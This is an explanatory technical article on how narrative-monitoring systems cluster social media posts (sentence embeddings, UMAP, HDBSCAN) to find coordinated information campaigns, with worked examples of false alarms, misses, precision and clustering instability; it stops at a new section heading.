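# Automated narrative monitoring of social media streams for detecting coordinated information campaigns

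## What narrative monitoring tries to detect

Narrative monitoring is the automated reading of large streams of news, messaging-channel posts and comments to find the storylines in them. Its users often look for information campaigns, which are planned efforts by a group of accounts or outlets to spread chosen storylines. Software sorts the texts by meaning, and an analyst decides whether any of the results deserve a closer look.

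In *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring*, Vykhopen, Skorik and colleagues (2026) ran a monitoring system on 11,466 documents from a single January day in Ukraine, taken from news portals, user comments and channels on the messaging app Telegram. The software sorted the documents into 1,063 groups, and a language model marked 118 of the groups as candidate narratives for an analyst to read. A different grouping method produced 303 groups and 53 candidates from the same documents. The length of the analyst's list therefore depends a good deal on the software, as well as on what people posted.

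The system works in four stages. Embedding turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Reduction shortens each list from hundreds of numbers to a handful while trying to keep similar texts close. Clustering finds dense groups of texts and leaves out isolated ones as "noise". Labelling passes texts from each cluster to a language model, which writes a one-sentence statement of their narrative, called the narrative label. All four stages use only the wording of the texts, not who posted them or whether the posters know each other, so a cluster is direct evidence of what people are saying but only indirect evidence of coordination.

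Defence agencies and public health authorities use narrative monitoring systems, according to Vykhopen and colleagues. Vykhopen's company, Mantis Analytics, grew out of a March 2022 volunteer project, and the technology news outlet AIN.Capital (2023) reported that it worked with Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council to follow the main narratives the enemy was promoting. Newsrooms are a newer market. *AI tool Arbiter tracks emerging disinformation* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a tool from the nonprofit lab SimPPL that groups similar posts, extracts claims and follows narratives across eight platforms. *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, lists Arbiter among several tools meant to replace CrowdTangle, which journalists used to track how content spread on Facebook and Instagram. Fact-checkers could also use automation because they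 track disinformation narratives by hand, which *DiNaM* (Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2025) calls highly time-consuming.

### One rumour, taken apart

Suppose a river floods a town and a relief charity opens a depot there. Over two days, among thousands of other posts, a woman writes that the charity sold forty donated generators at the market. A man writes that he queued two days for a blanket while the charity's vans drove off full. A third account asks how the charity's director can afford a new car.

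The topic of all three posts is flood relief. A topic asserts nothing, so nobody can disagree with it. The statement that forty generators were sold is a claim, a specific assertion in one text that somebody could check. The narrative is the general storyline that the posts support, something like "the charity is robbing the flood victims". *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the topic "Climate" from the narrative "Climate solutions won't work". Its test for a narrative label is whether a reader could agree or disagree with it and whether it is general enough to cover many texts.

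The question about the director's car doesn't assert theft, but it belongs to the same narrative as the other two posts. *PolyNarrative* (Nikolaidis, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2025), a collection of news articles with hand-made narrative labels, allows for this by defining a narrative as a recurring claim, overt or implicit, that promotes a particular interpretation of a news topic. A narrative can also cross topics. In the paper's example, an article on finance and an article for car enthusiasts both play down climate change. Posts on the same topic can also support opposite narratives. A neighbour who defends the charity writes about the same generators and the same market, in much the same words as the accusers, so software that sorts by subject will group her with them.

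There is no generally accepted definition of narrative. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) uses one from international relations, where a "strategic narrative" is a means by which political actors build a shared story of past, present and future to shape behaviour. This definition includes the actors' purpose, which is much harder to identify from a post than the storyline.

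Whether the charity rumour comes from a campaign depends on the accounts posting it. If the three posters are strangers who each wrote down what they saw or heard, the rumour is organic, meaning that it arose from people acting independently of any campaign. If a rival contractor pays twelve people to post variations on the theft story, that is a campaign, and the twelve are coordinating, meaning that they act together by arrangement. Official usage is narrower, and the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), reserves "campaign" for a coherent set of incidents with a unified objective. It counts something as an incident only if the actor intends to deceive. By this definition, it recorded 540 incidents worldwide in 2025, across about 10,500 channels and websites.

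Researchers tend to define coordination by its observable traces. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) surveyed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* and found definitions based on exceptional similarity between users, on the same action within minutes, or on a "surprising lack of independence". People acting by arrangement tend to leave these traces, but other causes can produce them too. The survey's own framework is even broader and includes viral trends where many people converge with nobody organising them. The narrow sense, acting by arrangement, is more useful for detecting campaigns because every breaking news story would count as coordination in the broad sense.

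### False, manipulative, coordinated

When people talk about disinformation, they often conflate the accusations that a claim is false, that a narrative is manipulative, and that a campaign is behind it. In the flooded town example, any one of these could be true without the other two.

Suppose the woman at the market mistook a transfer between depots for a sale. Her claim is false, but she believes it, and she isn't pushing a storyline or working with anyone. Suppose instead that the charity did sell forty generators, all broken, and published the accounts. A blogger sets the sale next to the director's salary and the new car, and leaves out that the generators were broken. Every sentence he writes is true, but the story of theft is still manipulative. Schneider and colleagues build their system around this case. They argue that effective manipulation rarely relies on falsehood alone, so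 they look for manipulative framing and do not check facts. Finally, suppose the charity's volunteers agree in a group chat to post the depot's address and an appeal for blankets at six every evening, under their own names. This is a coordinated campaign with a chosen message, but nothing in it is false or manipulative.

Coordination and inauthenticity also occur separately in real cases. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organised a mass reservation of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and left the organisers with empty seats. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security would not have treated this as "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the company's term for networks that mislead people, because the teenagers used no fake accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes the opposite case, a lone operator with one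 fake account, who is inauthentic but not coordinating with anyone. Platforms do not always agree on how to classify a campaign, even when the facts are known. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against Hong Kong's democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit noted its one-sided content but found no breach of its rules.

### Three levels of false alarm

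A false alarm in narrative monitoring can be a cluster, a narrative or a campaign that the system should not have flagged.

Clustering can group texts that share no coherent narrative. For example, posts about a charity's generators might be grouped with posts comparing generator prices and posts about a power cut two towns away. A language model asked to describe this group in one sentence will usually do so, and the analyst then reads a storyline that no author put forward. Vykhopen and colleagues suspected such a mixture in one of their largest clusters, which was linked to nearly every keyword they tested.

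At the narrative level, the cluster is coherent and accurately labelled, but the posts in it express legitimate opinion. The man in the blanket queue has a fair complaint. If the system files his post and fifty like it under "hostile narrative: relief agencies betray citizens", it has mistaken criticism for manipulation. Schneider and colleagues report a real case in which a German voter made support for a party conditional on the slogan "#Remigration". Their model classed the post as a fragment of a manipulative narrative, while the human rater judged it to be one citizen's political view. A list of known narratives does not remove the problem. Nikolaidis and colleagues stress that a claim can match an entry on their list without being disinformation.

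At the campaign level, the system or the analyst can mistake organic agreement for coordination. For example, a local paper runs the generator story at seven in the evening, and by eight several hundred residents have shared it with similar angry comments. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, list ordinary reasons why independent accounts act alike at the same moment: a trending topic, shared daily rhythms, or a very high rate of posting. They add that the usual methods for finding groups of accounts return a group from any data, even when every account acts alone. Corrections only partly solve this problem. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) compares each pair's behavior with what would be expected by chance, given their activity and the popularity of the items they shared. But it doesn't account for topics or communities,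 so two accounts can still look linked because they have the same interests.

Organic agreement looks especially suspicious during crises because a war, like a coordinated campaign, produces bursts of near-simultaneous posts on one subject. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels in English and Russian between March and August 2025. On 13 June, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, there were ten times as many messages about the region's conflicts as on the median day of that summer. One forward in ten came within roughly two minutes of the original post.

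### The matching misses

Misses happen at the same levels, and the earliest come before any software runs, because a post that nobody collects cannot appear in any cluster. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's collection excludes Arabic, Hebrew and Persian channels, which carry much of the discussion about the conflict, and 22% of the messages it does include are pictures or video with no text to embed. The EEAS likewise warns that it does not cover all regions or languages. Popularity filters can also cause misses. Farr, Prochaska and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments*, followed discussion on X about the United States' capture of Nicolás Maduro and kept only posts with at least 50 reposts. That is a sensible way to find what is prominent, but it misses campaigns that have not yet caught on, when a warning would be most useful.

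Clustering can discard collected posts as noise. Farr and colleagues' system set aside about half of the material in an average time window, and Schneider and colleagues' system set aside about 30% of the posts that had passed its filter for manipulation. Schneider and colleagues consider this a benefit because posts wrongly flagged by the filter tend to be isolated and are therefore removed. But the clustering step cannot distinguish a stray complaint from the first posts of a campaign. Schneider and colleagues' system required at least 400 posts per cluster, so a campaign that pushed a distinct storyline in 300 posts could not have formed one. Clustering can also lose most of a subject. In a collection with two main topics, the war in Ukraine and climate change, Upravitelev and colleagues found that one clustering system at its default settings left climate with about 2% of the narrative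 labels.

A narrative can also be lost when clustering merges it into a larger one. If the theft story joins a big cluster labelled "residents are angry at the slow flood response", the analyst never learns of the accusation of theft, even though all the posts are there. Vykhopen and colleagues suspect that one of their two grouping methods, which made 1,063 clusters, split single narratives into pieces, and that the other, which made 303, merged several narratives into one.

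In the last kind of miss, the theft narrative is on the list with a correct label, but the analyst, knowing how angry the town is, mistakes it for organic anger. The twelve paid accounts made this mistake easy by varying their wording and spacing out their posts. Language models can now do such rewording at almost no cost, and in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's tests, even the detectors that compare meaning missed the quieter campaigns.

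### Precision, recall and rare campaigns

Precision and recall summarise these errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and it falls as false alarms rise. Recall is the share of items that should be flagged that the system does flag, and it falls as misses rise. Both need to be reported for a specific level of detection, because the same output can have high precision for coherent clusters and very low precision for campaigns.

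For campaigns the trouble is that they are rare. Take a system that produces 200 clusters a day, 2 of them from a campaign. It flags 90% of the campaign clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which sounds like a good detector. The average day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign clusters | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Other clusters | 9.9 | 188.1 | 198 |
| All clusters | 11.7 | 188.3 | 200 |

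Recall is 90%. Precision is 1.8 divided by 11.7, or about 15%. Over ten days the analyst opens 117 flagged clusters and finds that 18 come from a campaign. In general, if *b* is the share of clusters that come from campaigns (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the share of other clusters wrongly flagged, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Catching every campaign cluster would raise the detector's precision only to about 17%, whereas cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to about 48%. Precision depends just as much on the base rate. The same detector would have a precision of about 95% on a test set where half of the clusters come from campaigns.

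Recall can mislead in a similar way. Schneider and colleagues had a rater judge 100 posts that their filter had flagged and 100 that it had not, and reported a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.92. Those figures imply that 66 of the flagged posts and 6 of the unflagged ones were manipulative. But the recall of 0.92 applies to this balanced sample, and in the full stream the filter flagged only about a tenth of the posts. Out of 1,000 posts in the stream, it would flag 100, 66 of them correctly, and miss 54 manipulative posts among the other 900 (6%). That puts recall at about 55%. Because the estimate relies on only six missed posts, the true figure could be well above or below that.

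Even this calculation covers only posts that somebody collected. Measuring a campaign detector's recall on a live platform would require a full list of the campaigns running there, and no such list exists. The usual substitute is the platform's own record of the accounts it has taken down, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that this record is incomplete and biased towards the kinds of campaign that platforms already know how to find.

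## How posts become clusters

A common way to turn posts into clusters is to embed them with a sentence encoder, reduce the embeddings' dimensions with UMAP, and group the results with HDBSCAN. This method spread through BERTopic, an open-source package that Maarten Grootendorst described in 2022.

BERTopic replaced an older family of methods based on word counts. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation (2003), treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a set of word frequencies. Such methods have little to count in a twenty-word post. They also miss synonyms. Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, points out that a document about "cars" and another about "automobiles" can appear unrelated. BERTopic instead compares meanings, then lists the words that distinguish each cluster.

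Schneider and colleagues adapted Grootendorst's topic-finding package to find narratives. They added their filter for manipulation, chose a different encoder and had a language model describe the clusters. They kept UMAP and HDBSCAN, along with most of the settings for both.

### From a post to a list of numbers

A sentence encoder is a neural network that converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers. Encoders usually start as language models that have already learned a lot about words by predicting missing text. The network computes a list of numbers for each word or word fragment and combines these, often by averaging, into one list for the whole text. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation*, studied health misinformation with a small encoder that produces 384 numbers per tweet. Schneider and colleagues used a large one that produces 4,096.

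Developers then train the network on pairs of texts that belong together. Each training step takes one text, its partner and a batch of unrelated texts, and computes a loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{\sum_x e^{s(a,x)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity of two embeddings, *a* is the text, *p* is its partner, *x* runs over the partner and the unrelated texts, and *τ* is a small constant. If the partner has a similarity of 0.8, two unrelated texts have 0.6 and 0.1, and *τ* is 0.1, the fraction is 0.88. Training adjusts the network to bring this fraction closer to 1, which moves the partner nearer and pushes the unrelated texts away, especially the one at 0.6.

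Which posts an encoder places close together depends on which pairs of texts its developers counted as belonging together. *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual sources of these pairs: sentences that people have rated for similarity, sentences where one implies the other, and search questions matched with passages that answer them. In a typical pair, one sentence describes a boy jumping on a skateboard and the other describes a boy doing a skateboard trick. Hardly any of this material trains an encoder to place two differently worded accusations against the same charity close together.

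The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

In the flooded town example, a simplified encoder could give each post only three numbers, measuring how much the post is about generators, how much it is about the charity, and whether it accuses the charity (positive) or defends it (negative). The individual numbers in real embeddings aren't this easy to interpret, but the arithmetic is the same.

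| Post | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the generator accusation |
|---|---|---|
| "The charity sold forty generators" | (2, 2, 1) | 1 |
| A neighbour's defence of the generator sale | (2, 2, −1) | 0.78 |
| "I queued two days for a blanket" | (0, 1, 1) | 0.71 |

The product of the lists for the accuser's post and the neighbour's defence is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, and both lengths are 3, so their similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. The post by the man in the blanket queue shares the accuser's narrative, but its similarity to the accuser's post is 0.71. By this measure, the accuser's post is closer to an opposing post about generators than to a supporting one about blankets.

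Some clustering tools need a distance measure, where smaller values mean more similar posts. Schneider and colleagues first scale every embedding to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two posts is then 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*), so ranking posts from nearest to farthest is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest cosine similarity.

### Other languages and instructions

A system that follows Ukrainian, Russian and German channels together needs a multilingual encoder. Developers often train one from a good English encoder. They give a second network an English sentence and its translation, and train it to match the English encoder's embedding of the English sentence for both. The sentence and its translation then get nearly the same embedding, so posts about the same storyline can form one cluster even when they are in different languages. The method works less well for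 languages with little translated text to train on. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) used a multilingual encoder for 1,286 Twitter users, of whom 87% wrote mostly in English and 7% in Italian.

Newer encoders also accept an instruction, a sentence that the user puts in front of every post. The network processes the two together, so the instruction shifts the resulting embedding. Schneider and colleagues instructed their encoder to "identify the strategic narrative, manipulative intent, and underlying disinformation motive" of each post. They wanted to group posts with the same motive, even when the subjects differ.

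The idea is sensible, but Schneider and colleagues did not report how the clusters would have looked without the instruction. Sun and colleagues consider instructions promising but warn that an encoder can follow them and still be insensitive to stance. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) provides a small piece of evidence. It tested how well encoders find texts that support a given narrative. One encoder from the same family as Schneider's scored 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second entry for it, apparently run with an instruction, scored 0.316.

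### Why subject comes through better than message

Sun and colleagues compared encoders with a baseline that records only which words a text contains. They used seven data sets in which the right answer depends on something the text implies, such as the author's stance or political leaning. Guessing was right 45% of the time, and the word baseline was right 62% of the time. Sentence-BERT, an early and widely used encoder, reached 65%, and the best encoder reached 75%. On the stance data set, Sentence-BERT scored 72.9%, slightly below the word baseline's 73.4%.

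Sun and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for the small encoders but understates the gains from the large ones. On political leaning, the word baseline got 42% right and the best encoder, built from a large language model, got 72%. A monitoring system that runs a small encoder for speed therefore loses a good deal of accuracy on this task.

Even these results overstate how well embeddings work for clustering. Some of the tests train a classifier on the embeddings, and a classifier can learn which few numbers encode stance. Clustering has no labels from which to learn this. In the example above, the last number separates accusers from defenders perfectly, but cosine similarity combines it with the two numbers that measure subject.

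Upravitelev and colleagues used the core messages of 17 climate change denial narratives as search queries and tested several methods of ranking 2,904 short texts by how well they matched each one. One narrative is that carbon dioxide is plant food. Its texts include a plain statement that no vegetation can exist without the gas and a long scientific rebuttal about tree growth in the Amazon. These two texts have almost no words in common.

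The score was mean average precision. For each correct text in a narrative's ranked list, precision is the share of texts from the top of the list through that text that are correct. If the only correct texts are at ranks 1 and 3, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and their average is 0.83. The final score is the mean of these averages over all narratives.

| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
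| Keyword ranking | 0.080 |
| Best plain encoder, no instruction | 0.299 |
| Encoder searching with ten invented posts per narrative | 0.494 |

Embeddings find far more than keywords do, but they still rank many wrong texts above right ones. In the remedy shown in the last row, a language model writes ten imaginary posts that argue for the narrative, and the encoder searches for texts like those. The improvement suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the gap between an abstract message and the concrete things people write. But on oil company advertisements, the best version of this method scored only 0.519 against the plain encoder's 0.499, and on a few dozen news articles the plain encoder did better.

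The scores also depended on how varied a narrative's texts were, which Upravitelev and colleagues measured by the average squared distance of the texts from their common centre. The plain encoder scored 52% lower on the more varied half of the narratives than on the less varied half, and the method with invented posts scored 33% lower. Embeddings easily handle a campaign that copies and pastes one message, but they have much more trouble when each account tells its own anecdote, and such a campaign also looks more like ordinary opinion.

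When opposing sides discuss the same subjects, a group's summary can even reverse the narrative. Upravitelev and colleagues also grouped texts by the people, things and ideas they mention together, and had a language model summarise each group. For the narrative that clean energy won't work, the summary favoured technological solutions, because critics and supporters both write about solar panels, turbines and costs. This method differs from clustering embeddings, but the cause of the reversal would be the same.

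Embeddings can also blur differences within a subject. Egger gives the example of two hotel reviews, one praising the breakfast buffet and the other the wine at dinner, that are grouped together under "food". Similarly, a monitoring system could group a claim that the charity stole generators with a claim that it handed them out late.

Sun and colleagues argue that the embeddings determine which texts the later stages receive together. If a cluster contains both accusers and defenders, the language model has to write one label for both sides. They partly accept the opposing view, that embeddings only need to sort texts roughly because a language model can work out the stance later.

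### UMAP: redrawing the neighbourhood

Clustering works badly on lists of 4,096 numbers. It is slow, and with so many dimensions most posts lie at similar distances from one another, so dense regions hardly stand out. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) describes a way to shorten the lists by building a network of neighbouring points and redrawing it in fewer dimensions.

For each post *i*, UMAP finds the *k* nearest other posts. Let *d*<sub>ij</sub> be the distance to neighbour *j*, and *ρ*<sub>i</sub> the distance to the nearest neighbour. The link from *i* to *j* gets the weight

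$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, and the weights fall as the distance grows. How fast they fall depends on *σ*<sub>i</sub>, which UMAP sets separately for each post so that the post's weights add up to log<sub>2</sub> *k*. With 15 neighbours, the sum is about 3.9.

The link from *i* to *j* can have a different weight from the link from *j* to *i*. UMAP merges the two weights *p* and *q* into *p* + *q* − *pq*, so 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.72. In the resulting network, each pair of posts has one weight, which is zero for most pairs.

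UMAP then gives every post a starting position in the new, smaller space and begins to move the posts around. It measures how close two posts are there with

$$v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^{2\beta}}$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the new position of post *i*, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on how tightly the user lets points pack. This value is 1 for posts in the same spot and approaches 0 as they move apart. The aim is to make *v* match *w* for every pair, by minimising

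$$-\sum_{i,j}\left[\,w_{ij}\log v_{ij} + (1-w_{ij})\log(1-v_{ij})\,\right]$$

This sum grows when linked posts lie far apart or unlinked posts lie close together. In practice, the program moves the posts in smaller and smaller steps, pulling linked posts towards each other and pushing each post away from a few randomly chosen ones.

Schneider and colleagues used BERTopic's usual settings of 15 neighbours and five dimensions, as did Sikosana and colleagues. Using five dimensions is a convention. It leaves more room to separate posts than two dimensions would, and still keeps the clustering fast. Cekini and colleagues tested several combinations and settled on 10 neighbours and two dimensions.

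The number of neighbours matters more for small campaigns. McInnes and colleagues explain that a low number preserves fine detail, a high number preserves the broad picture, and UMAP loses any structure smaller than the neighbourhood. For example, each post in a group of eight has only seven companions, so with 15 neighbours it also gets links to eight posts outside the group, which pull it outwards.

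### What the redrawing loses

UMAP keeps little information about the distance between groups. Suppose the posts about theft, blankets and football form three groups with no links between them. Every weight across groups is zero, so the sum above only penalises putting the groups too close together. Nothing in it places the blanket posts nearer to the theft posts than the football posts are. The starting positions preserve some of the larger arrangement, but McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP favours local distances over long ones and may be a poor choice when long distances matter most.

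Relative density is also distorted, which is more serious for a method that next looks for dense regions. Suppose a post's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. With *k* = 4 the weights must add up to 2, and they are 1, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.17. A post in a group three times as loose, with neighbours at 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, gets the same weights because *σ* triples along with the distances.

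UMAP can therefore give the same weights to posts written from one script and to loosely similar complaints from strangers, and draw both as equally dense groups. This removes a useful clue, since unusually similar wording is one sign of coordination. To measure how alike the posts in a cluster are, an analyst should compute cosine similarities from the original embeddings. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes DensMAP, a version that tries to preserve density, but the monitoring studies here use standard UMAP.

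UMAP can also show groups that aren't in the data. McInnes and colleagues ran it on points scattered evenly at random through a cube, and when it was set to use few neighbours, it turned chance irregularities into apparent structure. They compare this to people seeing constellations among the stars. The problem shrinks as the data grow, and they advise care with fewer than 500 points. A system that clusters a quiet channel hour by hour could easily have fewer posts than that in each run.

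### HDBSCAN by hand

Campello, Moulavi and Sander published HDBSCAN in 2013. It extends an older method, DBSCAN, which requires the user to fix one density threshold for the whole data set. HDBSCAN goes through all possible thresholds and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of them.

Eight posts on a line can show how the clustering works. Four accuse the charity of theft, three complain about a power cut, and one is about a lost dog. The user sets the minimum cluster size to three posts and has the program measure density by the distance from each post to its second-nearest neighbour.

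| Post | Subject | Position | Core distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Theft | 0 | 2 |
| B | Theft | 1 | 1 |
| C | Theft | 2 | 1 |
| D | Theft | 3 | 2 |
| E | Power cut | 10 | 4 |
| F | Power cut | 12 | 2 |
| G | Power cut | 14 | 4 |
| H | Lost dog | 30 | 18 |

The core distance is the distance from a post to its second-nearest neighbour. It is small in crowded places and large in empty ones. HDBSCAN uses it to define a new distance between posts, the mutual reachability distance:

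$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b) = \max\big(\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\big)$$

B and C stay 1 apart. E and F are 2 apart on the line, but E's core distance raises this to 4. The distance between the dog post and G rises from 16 to 18. Posts in sparse regions thus end up farther from all other posts, so a few stray posts are less likely to link two groups.

Next, HDBSCAN connects all the posts with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. Here the links are B–C (1), A–B and C–D (2 each), E–F and F–G (4 each), D–E (7) and G–H (18).

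HDBSCAN then cuts the links, starting with the longest, and records what breaks off. The record is called the condensed tree. It treats a break as a real split only if both parts have at least three posts:

- At distance 18 the dog post comes loose. One post is too few for a cluster, so the remaining seven carry on as the same group.
- At distance 7 the group breaks into four theft posts and three power-cut posts. Both parts are large enough, so this is a real split into two new clusters.
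- At distance 4 the power-cut cluster falls apart into single posts.
- At distance 2 the theft cluster loses A and D. Only B and C remain, and the cluster ends.

To decide which clusters to keep, HDBSCAN gives each one a stability score. It converts distance into density, *λ* = 1/distance, and adds up how long each post *p* stayed in the cluster *C* after it formed:

$$S(C) = \sum_{p \in C} (\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}})$$

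The theft cluster forms at distance 7 and ends at 2, so its score is 4 × (1/2 − 1/7) = 1.43. The power-cut cluster scores 3 × (1/4 − 1/7) = 0.32. The original group of all eight posts scores 1.06, from 1/18 for the dog post and 1/7 for each of the others. HDBSCAN keeps a parent cluster only if it scores higher than its children combined. Here the children total 1.75, so HDBSCAN keeps them as two separate clusters and labels the dog post as noise.

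The theft cluster scores high partly because its posts are half as far apart as the power-cut posts. UMAP tends to even out such differences in spacing before HDBSCAN runs.

### The smallest campaign that can form a cluster

If the minimum in this example is raised from three posts to four, the three power-cut posts are too few to form a cluster. The break at distance 7 then no longer counts as a split, which leaves the tree with no splits. By default, HDBSCAN does not return the whole data set as a single cluster, so it finds no clusters and labels every post as noise, including the four theft posts. The effect is this extreme only because the example is tiny, but it shows how much one setting can change the result.

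Any minimum cluster size, such as Schneider and colleagues' minimum of 400 posts, is a detection threshold. With a minimum of 25, a group of 15 posts cannot form a cluster, even if they are exact copies. When the 15 posts split from a larger group and HDBSCAN keeps that group as a cluster, they get its label and don't appear separately. If HDBSCAN instead keeps smaller clusters from within the larger group, the 15 posts become noise.

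The threshold applies to each batch of posts. A campaign that publishes 5 posts an hour for three days produces 360 posts, far above a minimum of 25. But if the system clusters each four-hour batch separately, each batch contains at most 20 of them. A batch must cover at least five hours for the campaign to form a cluster. Systems that update their clusters as posts arrive partly avoid this problem.

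The neighbour count used to calculate the core distance sets a less obvious threshold. In the example it was two; Sikosana and colleagues used 10, and Schneider and colleagues used 100. With a setting of 100, a group of 80 near-identical posts looks sparse, because each post's hundredth neighbour lies outside the group. Schneider and colleagues chose the high value to get only very coherent clusters, and note that higher values result in more posts being classed as noise.

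Lowering both settings lets smaller campaigns through, along with many more small clusters unrelated to any campaign. Sikosana and colleagues tried minimum sizes of 20, 50 and 80 and chose 50, mainly because of how well the top words in each cluster fitted together. That criterion favours readable clusters and doesn't test whether small campaigns get through.

The user also cannot simply ask for a certain number of clusters. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried BERTopic on Reddit discussions of AI in education and requested between 10 and 15 topics. They got 11 when they asked for 12, and five for every other request. An older word-count method found 18 topics in the same discussions, and they kept 17 of them.

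### Running it twice

Two runs on the same posts with the same settings can give different clusters. UMAP's output varies because it uses a fast approximate method to find neighbours and picks random posts to push apart. The random seed, a number that starts the random choices, determines which output the user gets. HDBSCAN adds little randomness, but a slight shift in a post's position can move it into another cluster or into noise.

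Researchers compare two runs with the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every pair of posts and asks whether the two runs agree about putting them together. Let *T* be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs, *P* and *Q* the numbers that share one in each run separately, and *N* the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - PQ/N}{(P+Q)/2 - PQ/N}$$

The term *PQ/N* is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. An index of 1 means the clusters are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

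Suppose one run puts posts 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and 4, 5 and 6 in another, and a second run moves post 3 to the other cluster. Of the 15 possible pairs of posts, the first run puts 6 in the same cluster and the second puts 7, with 4 pairs in common. The expected overlap by chance is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs, and the mean of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the adjusted Rand index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Moving one post out of six has therefore lowered the index from 1 to 0.32. Moving one post has far less effect in a larger data set, but an index of 0.72 still doesn't mean that 72% of posts stayed in the same cluster.

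Egger puts the agreement between runs of standard tools at about 0.72, but mentions the figure only in the introduction, doesn't report the runs behind it, and is presenting a rival method. Sikosana and colleagues, however, got nearly the same result when they ran their system ten times on a set of COVID-19 posts, changing only UMAP's random seed. The index between runs averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.77. The number of clusters varied between 42 and 48.

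Sikosana and colleagues made this check with a lighter set-up than their main analysis, which had found only five clusters in the same data set. The index therefore describes the lighter set-up. They still considered the clusters too unstable to report how many contained viral posts, because that count depends on where the boundaries fall. They also observe that a cluster can keep the same leading words while its members change. An analyst who sees the same label from one day to the next could then mistake a change in the cluster's size for growth, when the software had only moved the boundary.

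Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, which helps other people check the work, but it reproduces only one of many possible results. It is better to run the system several times and trust the clusters that recur. Egger's method does this by clustering the texts repeatedly, counting how often each pair ends up together, and forming the final clusters from those counts. Over three seeds, its agreement with the known categories varied by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.026 for BERTopic. On collections of at most 2,000 texts, it took an average of 65 seconds, compared with 11 for BERTopic.

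BERTopic's variation of 0.026 is small compared with an average score of 0.51. So a system can sort texts into broad subjects about equally well each time while many individual posts move between clusters. That may be good enough for an overview of the day's news, but it is a bigger problem for detecting a campaign of 30 posts, where losing six can push the cluster below a minimum size of 25.

### How much ends up as noise

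The share of posts that HDBSCAN leaves out varies widely, and it tends to be higher for social media posts than for articles:

| Study | Texts | Share left as noise | Why the figures differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egger | News articles, newsgroup posts, scientific abstracts | 9% to 28% | Four different collections |
| Schneider and colleagues | Political posts already filtered for manipulation | 30% to 44% | Minimum cluster size |
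| Sikosana and colleagues | COVID-19 posts | 37% to 40% | Random seed |
| Cekini and colleagues | 4.85 million tweets | 72.66% | One chosen configuration |

Cekini and colleagues got their high noise figure despite searching over UMAP's and HDBSCAN's settings and choosing the configuration with the best clustering quality and the least noise. The quality score was still only 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their material was replies, mentions and quotes, much of it presumably small talk, and they argue that many such messages have no strong theme. If they are right, most of the messages labelled as noise were labelled correctly.

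Forcing every post into a cluster has its own drawback. In *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) ran BERTopic 1,140 times on two collections with different settings. In the larger collection, the number of sentences left unclustered as noise ranged from about 42,000 to 62,000. Compton concludes that settings which reduce noise mostly do so by enlarging the largest clusters. The evidence is mixed, since one of the correlations behind this conclusion was positive in one collection and negative in the other. But the concern is reasonable for narrative monitoring, where an oversized cluster has a vaguer label and contains more stray posts.

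For detecting a campaign, the share of posts labelled as noise matters less than which posts they are. Near-copies lie close together in the embedding space and usually stay in a cluster. Posts that tell the same story through different anecdotes lie further apart, as the climate narratives did, and are more likely to be labelled as noise.

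## How clusters are named, followed over time and turned into alerts

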